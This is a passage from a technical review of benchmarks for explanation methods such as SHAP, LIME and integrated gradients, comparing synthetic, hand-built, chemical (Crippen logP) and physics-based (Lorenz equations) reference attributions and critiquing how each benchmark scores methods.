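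That score is the correlation between a method's attributions and the exact Shapley values. The table shows it for a neural network trained on the nonlinear additive data with $\rho = 0.5$, along with the results of two other tests. The removal test replaces one feature at a time with its expected value and correlates the resulting changes in the prediction with the attributions. The noise test measures how badly the attributions predict the effect of adding noise to the inputs, so lower scores are better.

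| Method | Correlation with exact Shapley values | Removal test | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.036 |
| SHAP | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.050 |
| LIME | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.053 |
| MAPLE | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.019 |
| L2X | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.025 |
| breakDown | −0.13 | 0.11 | 0.126 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.114 |

SHAPR is a version of SHAP that allows for correlated features, so its lead over SHAP is partly due to the choice of conditional Shapley values as the reference. MAPLE, which fits a linear model to similar cases, does best on the noise test. That test multiplies each score by the change in the feature, treating the scores as slopes, so it is closer to a test of sensitivity than of contribution. L2X, which picks out the most informative features, comes second on the noise test, although its scores are unrelated to the Shapley values. Liu and colleagues trained it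 on 1,000 rows, while its inventors used a million. breakDown, which removes features one after another, is the worst method in the first column but the best on another measure, which checks the effect of adding features in order of importance. It scored 0.562 on that measure, compared with 0.525 for random scores, so the measure hardly distinguishes between methods.

Stronger correlation between features generally lowered the results of the removal test. At $\rho = 0.99$, LIME lost up to 90% of its score. Some of this fall may come from the test itself. For a linear model, replacing $x_i$ with its expected value changes the prediction by

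$$w_i\,\big(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i \mid \text{the other features}]\big),$$

which is close to zero when the other features almost determine $x_i$. A method that correctly returned $w_i x_i$ would lose points too.

XAI-Bench can also imitate real data. Liu and colleagues measured the correlations between 11 properties of 4,898 wines, drew artificial wines from a Gaussian distribution with the same correlations, and gave each one a quality rating based on the most similar real wines. For a decision tree trained on these wines, the explanations' correlations with the exact Shapley values were 0.95 for SHAPR, 0.83 for SHAP and 0.75 for LIME, the same order as before. The artificial wines keep the averages and pairwise correlations of the real ones but lose any skew or more complicated dependence. Liu and colleagues call this a trade-off between realism and the availability of ground truth. The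 computation needed for exact Shapley values also limits the number of features.

The benchmark remains in use. Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, used it to test a network that writes a separate linear equation for every row:

$$\hat{y} = w_0(x) + \sum_j w_j(x)\,x_j.$$

Users can read the attributions directly from the equation. Hammer and colleagues added a training penalty that makes each row's equation also predict nearby points. On the piecewise constant data, this raised the correlation with the exact Shapley values from 0.34 to 0.81, about the same as LIME (0.82) and better than SHAP (0.67). On the linear data, every method scored 0.88 or 0.89, so the test did not distinguish between them.

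On the nonlinear additive data, no method scored above 0.13, and SHAP scored 0.09, compared with 0.81 in the original study. The reason is unclear, but the two studies used different networks, and a gap this large means that an XAI-Bench score is hard to interpret without the details of the set-up. Hammer and colleagues gave more weight to their own measure, on which their network's error was 0.13 for the piecewise constant data, compared with 3.20 for LIME and 4.38 for SHAP. This measure compares slopes, and the penalty used to train their network targets almost the same thing. The result is good evidence that the penalty works, but it is not a fair test of SHAP, which estimates contributions.

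### A network with weights set by hand

*XAI-Units* removes the uncertainty about what a trained network has learned by setting the weights of small networks by hand, so that each network computes a known rule exactly. Each rule isolates one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test checks one small part of a program. Most of the tables have ten features, and each test uses 1,000 rows.

One test concerns interactions between a continuous feature and a yes-or-no feature. The developers give the example of a credit score in which the importance of salary depends on whether the client is old or young. Suppose salary $x$ counts once for young clients ($c=0$) and twice for old ones ($c=1$):

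$$M(x,c) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } c = 0,\\ 2x & \text{if } c = 1.\end{cases}$$

For an old client with $x = 3$ the output is 6, and with a baseline of zero for both features it is 0. The benchmark obtains its reference by removing the salary first and the age second:

$$R_x = M(3,1) - M(0,1) = 6, \qquad R_c = M(0,1) - M(0,0) = 0.$$

The Shapley values are 4.5 for the salary and 1.5 for age. If the salary is added first, it contributes 3 and age contributes another 3. If age is added first, it contributes nothing and the salary contributes 6. The benchmark records a mean squared error of 2.25 for the Shapley values, although they are exactly what the definition requires. Removing age first would have changed the reference to 3 for each feature, because the weights determine what the network computes but not how to divide the credit for an interaction.

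The table gives the mean squared errors on the hand-built networks for the tests with a numerical reference. DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and input times gradient use the network's internals, and the other methods use only its outputs.

| Method | Weighted sum | Conflict | Interaction | Meaningful zero | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
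| Input times gradient | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 11.899 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Shapley sampling | 0 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| LIME (linear) | 0 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

All the methods pass the weighted-sum test, but none passes every test. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same quantity, yet KernelSHAP's error is more than eight times as large on the conflict test and about 35 times as large on AND and OR. Most of KernelSHAP's error on these tests must therefore come from poor estimation, not from the definition of Shapley values.

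In the conflict test, one feature cancels another: $x$ would add 6 to the output, but $c$ cancels it, so the output is 0. The benchmark removes $c$ first this time, which gives a reference of 6 for $x$ and −6 for $c$. In the hand-built network, $c$ switches off the hidden unit that carries $x$. The gradient is then zero, and the gradient-based methods assign zero to both features. The Shapley values are 3 for $x$ and −3 for $c$. All three sets of attributions sum to zero, as conservation requires, so we can't use conservation to decide which is right.

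The test with a meaningful zero uses a flawed reference. The reference replaces a feature with 0 and records the change in the output, so a feature that is already 0 always receives no credit. Yet the test is motivated by the example of a heart rate of 0, which should receive credit because it matters a great deal to a diagnosis.

Hand-built networks help find software bugs. On a test for classifiers, DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 where the developers expected almost none. They traced this to Captum, a popular software library, which normalised the scores at the wrong stage. Fixing the bug reduced the error to zero. On a trained network, the faulty scores could easily have been mistaken for a quirk of the model.

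Nobody uses networks like these in practice, and their wiring can affect the results, so a failure on one proves that a method can fail but not that it often will. When the developers trained ordinary networks on the conflict data, the error of integrated gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060, even though the trained networks only approximated the rule. They suspect that training spreads the conflict over many neurons, so that fewer gradients vanish. The data also contain only $c=0$ and $c=1$, while integrated gradients passes through values such as $c=0.5$, where two networks that agree on every row can still behave differently.

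### The true function and the fitted model

Another approach avoids training errors by explaining the formula itself, then repeats the test on trained models. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, does this with eight functions of eight features. One is additive, and the others contain interactions, such as $x_1 + x_2 + 5x_3x_4$. Oh first uses the true function as the model, so any error comes from the explanation method. Oh then fits a random forest, XGBoost (a widely used method that combines many decision trees) and a neural network to 3,000 rows with added noise.

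The study tests whether methods can find interactions, not whether they divide the credit correctly. The interaction between features $i$ and $j$ is the output with both features as they are, minus the output with $i$ replaced, minus the output with $j$ replaced, plus the output with both replaced. The replacements come from randomly chosen rows. For the term $5x_3x_4$, with both features evenly distributed between 0 and 1, the average works out as

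$$5\,(x_3 - 0.5)(x_4 - 0.5).$$

At $x_3 = 0.9$ and $x_4 = 0.8$ the interaction is 0.6. This number depends on which rows supply the replacements, but computing it does not require deciding how much of the product belongs to each feature.

Oh compared his method with k-SII, which extends Shapley values to pairs of features. The score is the share of truly interacting pairs that a method ranks at the top.

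| Model | Oh's method | k-SII |
|---|---|---|
| True function | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Random forest | 0.891 | 0.944 |
| XGBoost | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Neural network | 0.856 | 0.948 |

Both methods are almost perfect on the true functions, so neither has a serious error of its own under these conditions. The drop on the fitted models is harder to interpret because it combines errors of the model and the method. Oh's method drops more than the other, whereas model errors alone should affect both about equally. Oh attributes the difference mainly to random sampling, which can hide weak interactions when a function has several interactions.

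The additive function shows the models' own errors more clearly. Neither method found interactions in the true function, but both found small ones in every fitted model, with k-SII values up to about 4% of the output's standard deviation in the random forest. These interactions probably exist in the forest, so a method that reports them may be faithful to the model, although a data-level benchmark would penalise it. Similarly, when one feature was nearly a copy of another, XGBoost relied mainly on one of them, and Oh's method classed the other as inactive in 72% of cases.

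A correct interaction value does not show how the features interact. Suppose two features are each on half the time. If the output is 1 when either is on, and both are on, each makes the other unnecessary, and the interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0.75 = -0.25$. If the output is 1 only when both are on, and just one is on, the missing feature blocks the other, but the interaction is still $0 - 0.5 - 0 + 0.25 = -0.25$. Oh's method labels such cases differently, and its labels for fitted models matched those for the true function about 95% of the time.

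The two-level design would work equally well for ordinary attributions, at least for methods that need only a model's outputs. But it requires a known formula, and Oh's formulas are short and mostly have independent inputs. They are much simpler than the systems people need explained.

### Synthetic flights and a borrowed yardstick

Islam and colleagues started from real data instead. They had records of 7.6 million flights in Europe between May and October 2019, with 42 features and the take-off delay of each flight. Their procedure produces a synthetic dataset that others can use without seeing the original records:

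1. Sort the flights into six clusters with different average delays.
2. Pick 300 flights at random from each cluster and make 100 altered copies of each, which gives 180,000 cases. The alterations are random changes to the continuous features that average zero.
3. Give each copy a delay drawn at random from the range of its cluster.
4. Train XGBoost on 144,000 of the cases and keep 36,000 for testing.

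The distributions of the individual features stay close to those in the original data, with an average difference of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). But the third step breaks much of the link between the features and the delay. Within a cluster the delay is random, so no feature contributes to one flight being later than another. There is also no formula for calculating contributions, so the dataset has no data-level ground truth of the kind the climate benchmark has.

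Islam and colleagues therefore took their reference from a method of their own, *additive case-based reasoning*. It predicts a flight's delay by averaging the delays of the three most similar flights, using XGBoost's overall importance values $\omega_j$ to decide which features matter most for similarity. It then multiplies each feature's value by its importance and rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction $\hat{y}$:

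$$R_j = \gamma\,x_j\,\omega_j, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\hat{y}}{\sum_k x_k\,\omega_k}.$$

They used this yardstick to compare SHAP and LIME.

| | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with the yardstick's ranking (1 = perfect) | 0.852 | 0.844 |
| Features shared with the yardstick's top five | 5 | 3 |
| Change in prediction from altering the top five features | 27.0% | 20.8% |
| Change in prediction from altering the bottom five features | 16.0% | 18.2% |

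Islam and colleagues conclude that SHAP is better. The difference in ranking is tiny compared with the variation among individual flights, whose scores vary by about 0.04 around either average. The last two rows are stronger evidence because they measure how XGBoost's predictions respond to changed feature values, without using the yardstick. Across the whole dataset, SHAP separated influential from uninfluential features, but LIME's separation was not statistically significant. Within single clusters, both methods succeeded, and in one cluster LIME's gap was larger than SHAP's.

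### Why scores that add up can still be wrong

Additive case-based reasoning is defended as a benchmark partly on the grounds of conservation, meaning that its scores always add up to the prediction. But rescaling guarantees this for almost any set of numbers. Suppose a flight's delay equals the late arrival of the aircraft minus the slack in the schedule. With 30 minutes of late arrival and 20 minutes of slack, the predicted delay is 10 minutes, and the true contributions are 30 and −20. If both features have an importance of 0.5, the method starts with 15 and 10, multiplies them by 0.4, and returns 6 and 4. These scores add up to 10, but the slack has a positive score even though it reduces the delay. Changing the importance values doesn't correct the sign, because XGBoost never produces negative ones.

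Conservation gives only one equation for each flight's 42 unknown scores in this dataset, so it can't determine them. Hammer and colleagues show the same problem with a simpler example, the function $x_1 + 3x_2$ at the point $(2, 4)$. The correct weights are 1 and 3, but weights of 7 and 0 also predict 14, with contributions of 14 and 0 instead of 2 and 12. Similarly, a trained network in one of their experiments predicted almost as well as the noise in the data allowed, even though its weights for both features were close to zero and the constant term made up most of the prediction.

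The yardstick also uses a different baseline from SHAP. SHAP explains the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, while additive case-based reasoning divides up the whole prediction, so the two would often disagree even if both were correct.

Another of the comparisons favours the yardstick by construction. Islam and colleagues use the coefficient of quartile variation,

$$\mathrm{CQV} = \frac{Q_3 - Q_1}{Q_3 + Q_1},$$

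where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the data lie. They expect a good method's attributions to vary about as much as the feature values do. Multiplying every value by the same number leaves the CQV unchanged, and the yardstick's scores are feature values multiplied by $\gamma\omega_j$, where only $\gamma$ differs between flights. It is no surprise that they follow the feature values closely. For a squared term the expectation is wrong. If a feature's quartiles are 1 and 3, its CQV is 0.5, but the quartiles of its true contributions are 1 and 9, with a CQV of 0.8. A perfect method would look too variable.

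Islam and colleagues checked the yardstick by altering the features it ranked highest and lowest, as they did for SHAP and LIME. The gap between the two sets of features was 11.1 percentage points for the yardstick and 11.0 for SHAP. By this test, the yardstick ranks features reasonably well, but no better than SHAP, one of the methods it is meant to evaluate.

The reference in XAI-Bench is also an attribution method, but it has a firmer basis because exact Shapley values are the correct reference for testing how well SHAP and similar methods estimate them. If the model is additive and the features are independent, each feature's exact Shapley value is also its own term minus the average of that term, so there is no shared credit to divide. The numbers from additive case-based reasoning are not known to be right for any comparable general class of models, even additive ones, as the late-flight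 example shows. A method that disagrees with them may be wrong, or it may be more accurate than they are.

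## Reference attributions from chemistry and physics

Some scientific rules give each input's contribution to the output without relying on another attribution method. Certain properties of a molecule are approximately the sum of contributions from its atoms, and physicists know the exact equations of some simple systems. Researchers can apply such a rule to realistic inputs, train a model on the results and check explanations of the model's predictions against the rule.

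### Real molecules with invented properties

Matveieva and Polishchuk (2021), in *Benchmarks for interpretation of QSAR models*, made six datasets for testing explanations of QSAR models, which predict a molecule's properties from its structure. They took real molecules from the public database ChEMBL and gave them properties that follow simple rules. Each dataset has about 7,000 molecules for training and 3,000 for testing.

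Four datasets have numerical targets: the number of nitrogen atoms, the number of nitrogens minus the number of oxygens, half the total number of nitrogens and oxygens in molecules that contain equally many of each, and the number of amide groups. An amide group is a nitrogen attached to a carbon that has a double bond to an oxygen. The other two are for classification. A molecule is active in one if it contains an amide, and in the other if it has a hydrogen-bond donor and an acceptor 9 to 10 ångströms apart, which imitates the way a drug fits its target.

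The epilepsy drug levetiracetam shows how the rules work. Besides hydrogen, it has eight carbons, two nitrogens and two oxygens, and it contains two amide groups.

| Task | Target for levetiracetam | Expected contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen count | 2 | 1 for each nitrogen |
| Nitrogen minus oxygen | 0 | 1 for each nitrogen, −1 for each oxygen |
| Half-sum | 2 | 0.5 for each nitrogen and oxygen |
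| Amide count | 2 | 1 for each of the six amide atoms |
| Amide present | active | 1 for each of the six amide atoms |

Matveieva and Polishchuk explained their models by occlusion, deleting one atom at a time. Occlusion applied to the rules themselves gives exactly the expected contributions in the first three rows. The amide count is different because deleting any one of an amide's three atoms destroys the whole group. In a molecule with two amides, each of the six amide atoms gets a score of 1, so the scores add up to 6 although the target is 2. Shapley values would give each atom one third. The reference suits occlusion, and Matveieva and Polishchuk allow an alternative for methods that satisfy conservation.

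Levetiracetam also shows why occlusion can fail on the classification version. If one amide loses an atom, the other still makes the molecule active, so the prediction hardly changes and the deleted atom gets almost no credit. To measure this, Matveieva and Polishchuk took the highest-scoring atoms, as many as there were true ones, and calculated the share that were correct. For one gradient boosting model, which combines many decision trees, this share fell from 0.98 in molecules with one amide to 0.69 in molecules with two. For a graph network, which works directly on the atoms and their bonds, it fell from 0.98 to 0.56. The regression task is easier to explain here because the number of amides drops by 1 whenever one disappears.

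### Accurate models with inaccurate explanations

Before relying on the explanations, Matveieva and Polishchuk checked that the models had learned the rules. They made about 300,000 altered molecules for each task by swapping groups of up to three atoms. The most accurate regression models did almost as well on these as on the original test molecules, so the models were probably not exploiting an accidental pattern in the data.

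The table compares some of the regression models. All except the graph network receive a *fingerprint*, a list of the small fragments or pairs of atoms that a molecule contains. For nitrogen minus oxygen, the last column covers only the nitrogens, but the results for the oxygens were similar.

| Task | Model | $R^2$ on test molecules | Share of true atoms found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen count | Random forest, atom pairs | 0.82 | 0.92 |
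| Nitrogen count | Graph network | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Nitrogen minus oxygen | Partial least squares, atom pairs | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Nitrogen minus oxygen | Gradient boosting, atom pairs | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Nitrogen minus oxygen | Graph network | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Amide count | Random forest, fragment counts | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Amide count | Support vector machine, fragment counts | 0.85 | 0.93 |

More accurate models generally had better explanations, but accuracy poorly predicted how good an individual model's explanations were. The graph network was among the best at predicting the number of nitrogens minus the number of oxygens, yet its explanations missed more than a third of the nitrogens. In a sample of 100 molecules, they often gave an oxygen's negative score to the carbon or sulfur next to it, and a nitrogen's positive score to the atoms next to it.

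The task with the donor and acceptor was the hardest. In the best model, the two highest-scoring atoms included 54% of the true ones, and the top five included 77%. Some models that predicted this property moderately well ranked the atoms no better than chance. Scoring larger fragments helped these weaker models. In one, scoring atoms individually identified 15% of the true atoms, while the two highest-scoring fragments contained 44%.

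Matveieva and Polishchuk also measured the error in the contributions themselves, in the target's units, which few benchmarks do. They gave this error less weight than the ranking because chemists mostly want to know which atoms to change. The two measures largely agreed in the regression tasks.

### Atoms that always occur together

The half-sum dataset tests what happens when two features carry the same information. Every molecule in it has as many nitrogens as oxygens, so a model can predict the target by counting either element or both. Linear models, support vector machines and the graph network mostly gave the two elements similar credit, while random forests and gradient boosting tended to favour one.

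A gradient boosting model trained on fragment counts gave far more credit to oxygen than to nitrogen. Its explanations found all of the true atoms when Matveieva and Polishchuk counted only oxygens as true, and none when they counted only nitrogens. With both elements counted as true, the share found was 0.98 despite this imbalance, because the nitrogens still ranked above all atoms other than the oxygens.

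Matveieva and Polishchuk consider equal credit desirable, since a chemist who saw only the oxygens highlighted would get an incomplete picture. But the expected value of 0.5 per atom is a convention, because a model that counts only the oxygens fits the data equally well. For such a model, a heatmap that highlights only the oxygens is faithful, even though it disagrees with this data-level reference.

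Real molecules also contain correlations that nobody planted. In *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, Sundar and Colwell (2020) invented binding rules that require three fragments, such as a benzene ring, an alkyne (a carbon–carbon triple bond) and a hydroxyl group. They trained classifiers on 600 active and 600 inactive molecules for each rule. Many of the classifiers were very accurate, but their explanations often left out the benzene and credited ethers, which the rule does not require. Ethers often link the required fragments in real molecules, so they are correlated with activity.

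Sundar and Colwell used the wrongly credited atoms to design molecules that the classifiers misclassified. This is good evidence that the classifiers had learned the wrong rule and that the explanations reflected it correctly. Adding inactive molecules with two of the three fragments made the models less likely to overlook a required fragment, but they still credited irrelevant ones. Realistic inputs make a benchmark more relevant to practice but make it harder for a model to learn the intended rule.

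### The Crippen logP table

Invented properties can be as simple as their designers like. Lipophilicity is a property that chemists actually use: it describes how strongly a molecule prefers oil to water, and it affects how a drug moves through the body. Chemists measure it as logP, the logarithm of the ratio between a molecule's concentrations in octanol, an oily alcohol, and in water. In 1999 Wildman and Crippen published a table that estimates it by adding up one number per atom:

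$$\log P = \sum_i a_i.$$

The contribution $a_i$ depends on the atom's element and immediate surroundings. The table has about 100 atom types. *Using GNN property predictors as molecule generators* (2024) trains a network to recognise 69 of them and reports that a carbon atom's contribution ranges from −0.82 to 0.54.

Wildman and Crippen estimated each atom type's contribution to logP by fitting to measured values. These contributions are exact for the Crippen estimate, which is their sum over the atoms in a molecule, but only approximate for measured logP.

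Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues turned the table into an attribution benchmark in 2020. Henderson, Clevert and Montanari (2021), in *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity*, describe the design and repeat the test with 80 networks for each set-up. Their best method was class activation mapping, which scores atoms using the weights of the network's last layer. When the task was to predict whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, it separated the right atoms from the others almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. On the logP task, its scores correlated with the table at only 0.27, and Grad-CAM's at 0.13 to 0.18.

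Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues trained the networks on measured solubility in water, not logP, so the low scores don't show that the methods are bad at explaining regression models. Solubility is related to logP but also depends on other things, such as how tightly the molecules hold together as a solid. An explanation could be entirely correct for solubility and still differ from the table. Henderson and colleagues pointed this out and suggested training on logP instead, but kept the original design so that their results would be comparable.

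Rasmussen, Christensen and Jensen (2023), in *Do machines dream of atoms?*, carried out the suggestion. They calculated the Crippen logP of up to 150,000 molecules, trained a random forest on the results and tested it on another 5,000. To explain a prediction, they removed every fragment that contained a given atom from the fingerprint and recorded the change. They measured agreement as

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_i R_i\,a_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i R_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}},$$

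where $R_i$ is the score of atom $i$. An overlap of 1 is a perfect match, apart from scale.

The average overlap was 0.54, compared with 0.32 for a control that gives every atom in a molecule the same score. Part of the shortfall comes from the fingerprint, because removing one atom's fragments also removes information about its neighbours, so the method assigns the effect of a whole group to a single atom. Rasmussen and colleagues therefore made a second reference that adds up the table's contributions over the same fragments. This raised the average overlap to 0.75, but the control's overlap also rose, to 0.61, so the second reference is easier to match.

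The overlap can be good even when the amounts are wrong. For one molecule, the forest predicted a logP of 3.58 when the true value was 0.02, yet the overlap was 0.49, close to the average. An explanation can also be poor when the prediction is accurate. For another molecule, the prediction was off by only 0.01, but the overlap with the second reference was −0.33. For 13% of the molecules, even the sum of the scores had the wrong sign.

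### What happened to the chlorine

Rasmussen and colleagues also trained a graph network and explained its predictions by deleting atoms, as Matveieva and Polishchuk had done. The network was far more accurate than the random forest, with a typical error of 0.16 compared with 0.75, but the average overlap with the table fell to 0.47. Many of its heatmaps were almost perfect, but many others were bad.

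One of the poor explanations gave a chlorine atom a negative score, although chlorine raises logP. Because the rule is known, Rasmussen and colleagues could check whether the error came from the network or the explanation method. They replaced the chlorine with hydrogen, which makes a valid molecule. The network's prediction fell by 0.68, close to the correct 0.65, so the network had learned chlorine's effect. But when they deleted the chlorine from the network's input, the prediction rose by 0.53.

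The cause was in the description of the neighbouring carbon. Each atom's description included the number of hydrogens and the number of other atoms bonded to it. Deleting the chlorine left the carbon with one neighbour too few and no hydrogen in its place, which cannot occur in a real molecule of this kind. When Rasmussen and colleagues retrained the network without these two features, deleting the chlorine lowered the prediction by 0.61, as it should.

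The same flaw may have contributed to the graph network's poor results in the earlier experiments. Matveieva and Polishchuk suspected that either the deletion method or an overly complex internal representation caused those results. The flaw is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the average overlap fell from 0.47 to 0.45 after retraining.

Deleting an atom also measures something slightly different from the atom's contribution in the table, because even in the exact formula, removing an atom can change its neighbour's type and therefore the neighbour's contribution. Janssen, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026), in *When machine learning models learn chemistry I*, found a related effect in pairs of molecules that differ in one small part. A carbonyl group, for example, contributes +0.11 next to an aromatic ring but −0.15 in an aliphatic setting. Across 2,544 pairs, the table's contributions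 for the changed part alone explained 93% of the variation in the logP differences, and adding one neighbouring atom increased that share.

Janssen and colleagues then trained two models on Crippen logP and explained both by replacing each atom with other elements and averaging the changes in the prediction. The graph network was more accurate than the linear model, with a squared correlation of 0.93 on test molecules compared with 0.72. Its explanations of the whole molecule were also better, with a squared correlation of 0.64 with the true logP differences, compared with 0.05 for the linear model. This seems to contradict the result of Rasmussen and colleagues, whose more accurate model had the worse heatmaps, but they changed the explanation method along with the model. Janssen and colleagues used the same method for both models, so theirs is the fairer test of whether more accurate models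 have better explanations.

Janssen and colleagues also report how well the scores match the model's own predictions, but part of that agreement follows from how the scores are calculated. Suppose two molecules are identical except that one has a chlorine where the other has a fluorine. Replacing that atom with each of a dozen other elements produces nearly the same set of molecules in both cases. The average predictions for the two sets almost cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, so the difference between the scores is close to the difference between the original predictions, whatever the model has learned.

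Researchers also use the table as an informal check. *MolLedger* (2026), which introduces a graph network with built-in atom contributions, shows the Crippen values next to heatmaps from several methods. The methods sometimes give the same atoms opposite scores, even when they explain the same network. In one of the examples, the network predicts logD, a version of lipophilicity that also depends on how much of the substance carries an electric charge in water. LogD is closer than solubility to the property the table describes, but it is still a different property.

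### References from the Lorenz equations

Sums over atoms avoid most of the disputes about interactions. Higgs and colleagues chose a system that has them, the Lorenz-63 equations, which Edward Lorenz derived in 1963 from a model of fluid heated from below:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28-z)-y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

The state $(x,y,z)$ circles around one of two lobes shaped like a butterfly's wings and occasionally crosses to the other. Near the crossing, a tiny change in the starting state can determine which lobe comes next. Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to predict all three variables 0.25 time units ahead, and it reached an $R^2$ of 0.9999 on test data.

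They derived their references from the equations alone, without using the network. First they calculated how a small change in each starting variable alters each forecast variable. This gives nine derivatives $J_{ji}$ for every state, where $i$ is the starting variable and $j$ the forecast variable. Meteorologists use the same calculation to trace forecast errors. Writing $s$ for the starting state and $s'$ for a baseline, the three references are

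$$J_{ji}(s), \qquad s_i\,J_{ji}(s), \qquad (s_i-s_i')\int_0^1 J_{ji}\big(s'+\alpha(s-s')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The first is the sensitivity. The second follows the formula of input times gradient, and the third follows that of integrated gradients.

The three formulas give $x$ different attributions for a single short step, though all three values follow exactly from the physics. Over 0.01 time units, the product $xy$ adds about $0.01\,xy$ to $z$, which is 0.20 at $x=4$ and $y=5$. The first formula gives $x$ the sensitivity of this term to $x$, which is $0.01 \times 5 = 0.05$. The second multiplies that sensitivity by $x$ and gives 0.20, the entire term. It also gives $y$ 0.20, so it counts the product twice. The third, with a baseline of zero, gives 0.10 to each.

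Higgs and colleagues compared seven explanation methods with these references at 500 states. The methods fell into three groups, each closest to its own reference:

- **Sensitivity:** the gradient.
- **Attribution with a built-in baseline:** input times gradient and three LRP rules.
- **Attribution with a chosen baseline:** integrated gradients and exact Shapley values.

The gradient had almost no correlation with the methods in the second group. Methods in the two attribution groups agreed fairly well on signs, matching their own group's reference in 90% to 100% of cases and the other group's in 65% to 76%. They agreed much less on the size of the scores, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with their own group's reference, leaving out one LRP rule, and only 0.19 to 0.33 with the other group's.

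That LRP rule, which passes on only positive signals, also mixed up signs in the climate benchmark. Its correlation with input times gradient was 0.68, while the other two rules reached 0.95, so even methods in the same group are not interchangeable.

Higgs and colleagues conclude that the groups answer different questions. The baseline determines how different the questions are. When they replaced missing values with values from real states close to the one being explained, the pattern of Shapley values came to resemble the gradient's, because a contribution measured from a nearby baseline reflects the effect of a small change.

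The high scores within groups are weaker evidence for the methods than they may seem. Each reference is an existing method's formula with the true derivatives in place of the network's. If the network reproduced the equations perfectly, input times gradient would match its reference exactly, even though that method counts products twice. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether the network has learned the right derivatives. It can't show which formula divides an interaction correctly, and Higgs and colleagues say that each reference is a ground truth only for its own group.

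### Good forecasts from the wrong derivatives

Surprisingly, the explanations in this experiment tended to agree least with the physics in the stable lobes, where the network's forecasts were best, and most near the crossing between the lobes, where the forecasts were worst.

To measure this, Higgs and colleagues calculated how unevenly the system stretches small changes at each state. This unevenness is greatest near the crossing. As it increased, the forecast error tended to rise, with a rank correlation of 0.23, while the disagreement between explanation and reference tended to fall, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80 for six of the seven methods.

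Their explanation is that small errors don't grow in the stable lobes, so a network can have the wrong derivatives there and still forecast well. Near the crossing, small errors grow quickly, so a network has to get the dominant direction of growth right to forecast at all.

The measure of disagreement may add to the effect, because it compares the overall pattern of the nine scores and ignores their scale. If the network's derivatives are wrong by 0.5 everywhere, the pattern hardly changes where the largest true derivatives are around 5, but it can change completely where they are around 0.5. The network would then look worse in the lobes even if it had learned the derivatives there just as precisely. The link with forecast error is also weak, so this is a tendency that may not hold for single forecasts. Even so, an $R^2$ of 0.9999 did not guarantee correct derivatives throughout, and someone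 who judged the explanations by forecast accuracy would have trusted them in the wrong places.

### Why few fields have such rules

An independent rule lets researchers find out why an explanation is wrong, as with the chlorine atom and the Lorenz derivatives. On real data without a rule, the same heatmaps would only have looked odd. Matveieva and Polishchuk argue that a method that fails on simple synthetic data is unlikely to work on harder data, and that success is weaker evidence for a method than failure is against it. Their caution about success is justified, since occlusion did well at counting nitrogens but struggled with a molecule that had two amides.

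Rules that can supply reference attributions are rare because they must be exact, cover many realistic inputs and give each feature's contribution. Lipophilicity comes close because the effects of separate atoms nearly add up. This is not true of most properties people need to predict, and when an exact rule exists, there is often little need for a machine-learning model. Higgs and colleagues call the Lorenz system a best case. It has three variables and known equations, while real weather models have millions of variables and only approximate the atmosphere, so references derived from them would also be approximate.

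In *When machine learning models learn chemistry II* (Janssen, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026), a random forest predicts how strongly molecules block Factor Xa, a protein involved in blood clotting. This strength depends on how the whole molecule fits the protein. Differences in atom scores between pairs of molecules had a squared correlation with the measured differences in strength of 0.92 for training molecules but 0.08 for test molecules. The forest still predicted the strength of test molecules reasonably well, with a squared correlation of 0.63. It may have learned the wrong atoms, the explanation method may have misrepresented what it learned, or binding strength may not divide into atom contributions at all. Researchers have no table of atom contributions to check the scores against, as they do for Crippen logP.

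## Tests that need no ground truth

Most people who explain a regression model, like the chemists who studied Factor Xa, have a trained model and real data but no list of correct contributions. They can still change the input or the model and check whether the outcome fits the explanation, as Islam and colleagues did when they altered the top five features of each flight.

### Removing features from the input

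Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the most popular of these tests, *deletion* and *insertion*, in 2018. A deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature with its baseline value and record the model's prediction.
3. Replace the next feature too, and continue until every feature is at its baseline value.
4. Add up the recorded predictions.

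Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, define the score as

$$\text{deletion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f(x \text{ without its top } i \text{ features}).$$

In a deletion test, a low score is good because it means the prediction fell quickly. Take $f = 2a + b^2$ at $(3,2)$ with a baseline of zero. Removing $a$ first lowers the prediction from 10 to 4 and then to 0, for a score of $4 + 0 = 4$. Removing $b$ first lowers it to 6 and then to 0, for a score of $6 + 0 = 6$, so the order that matches the true contributions scores better. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the features in order, and a high score is good. Restoring $a$ first gives $6 + 10 = 16$, and restoring $b$ first gives $4 + 10 = 14$.

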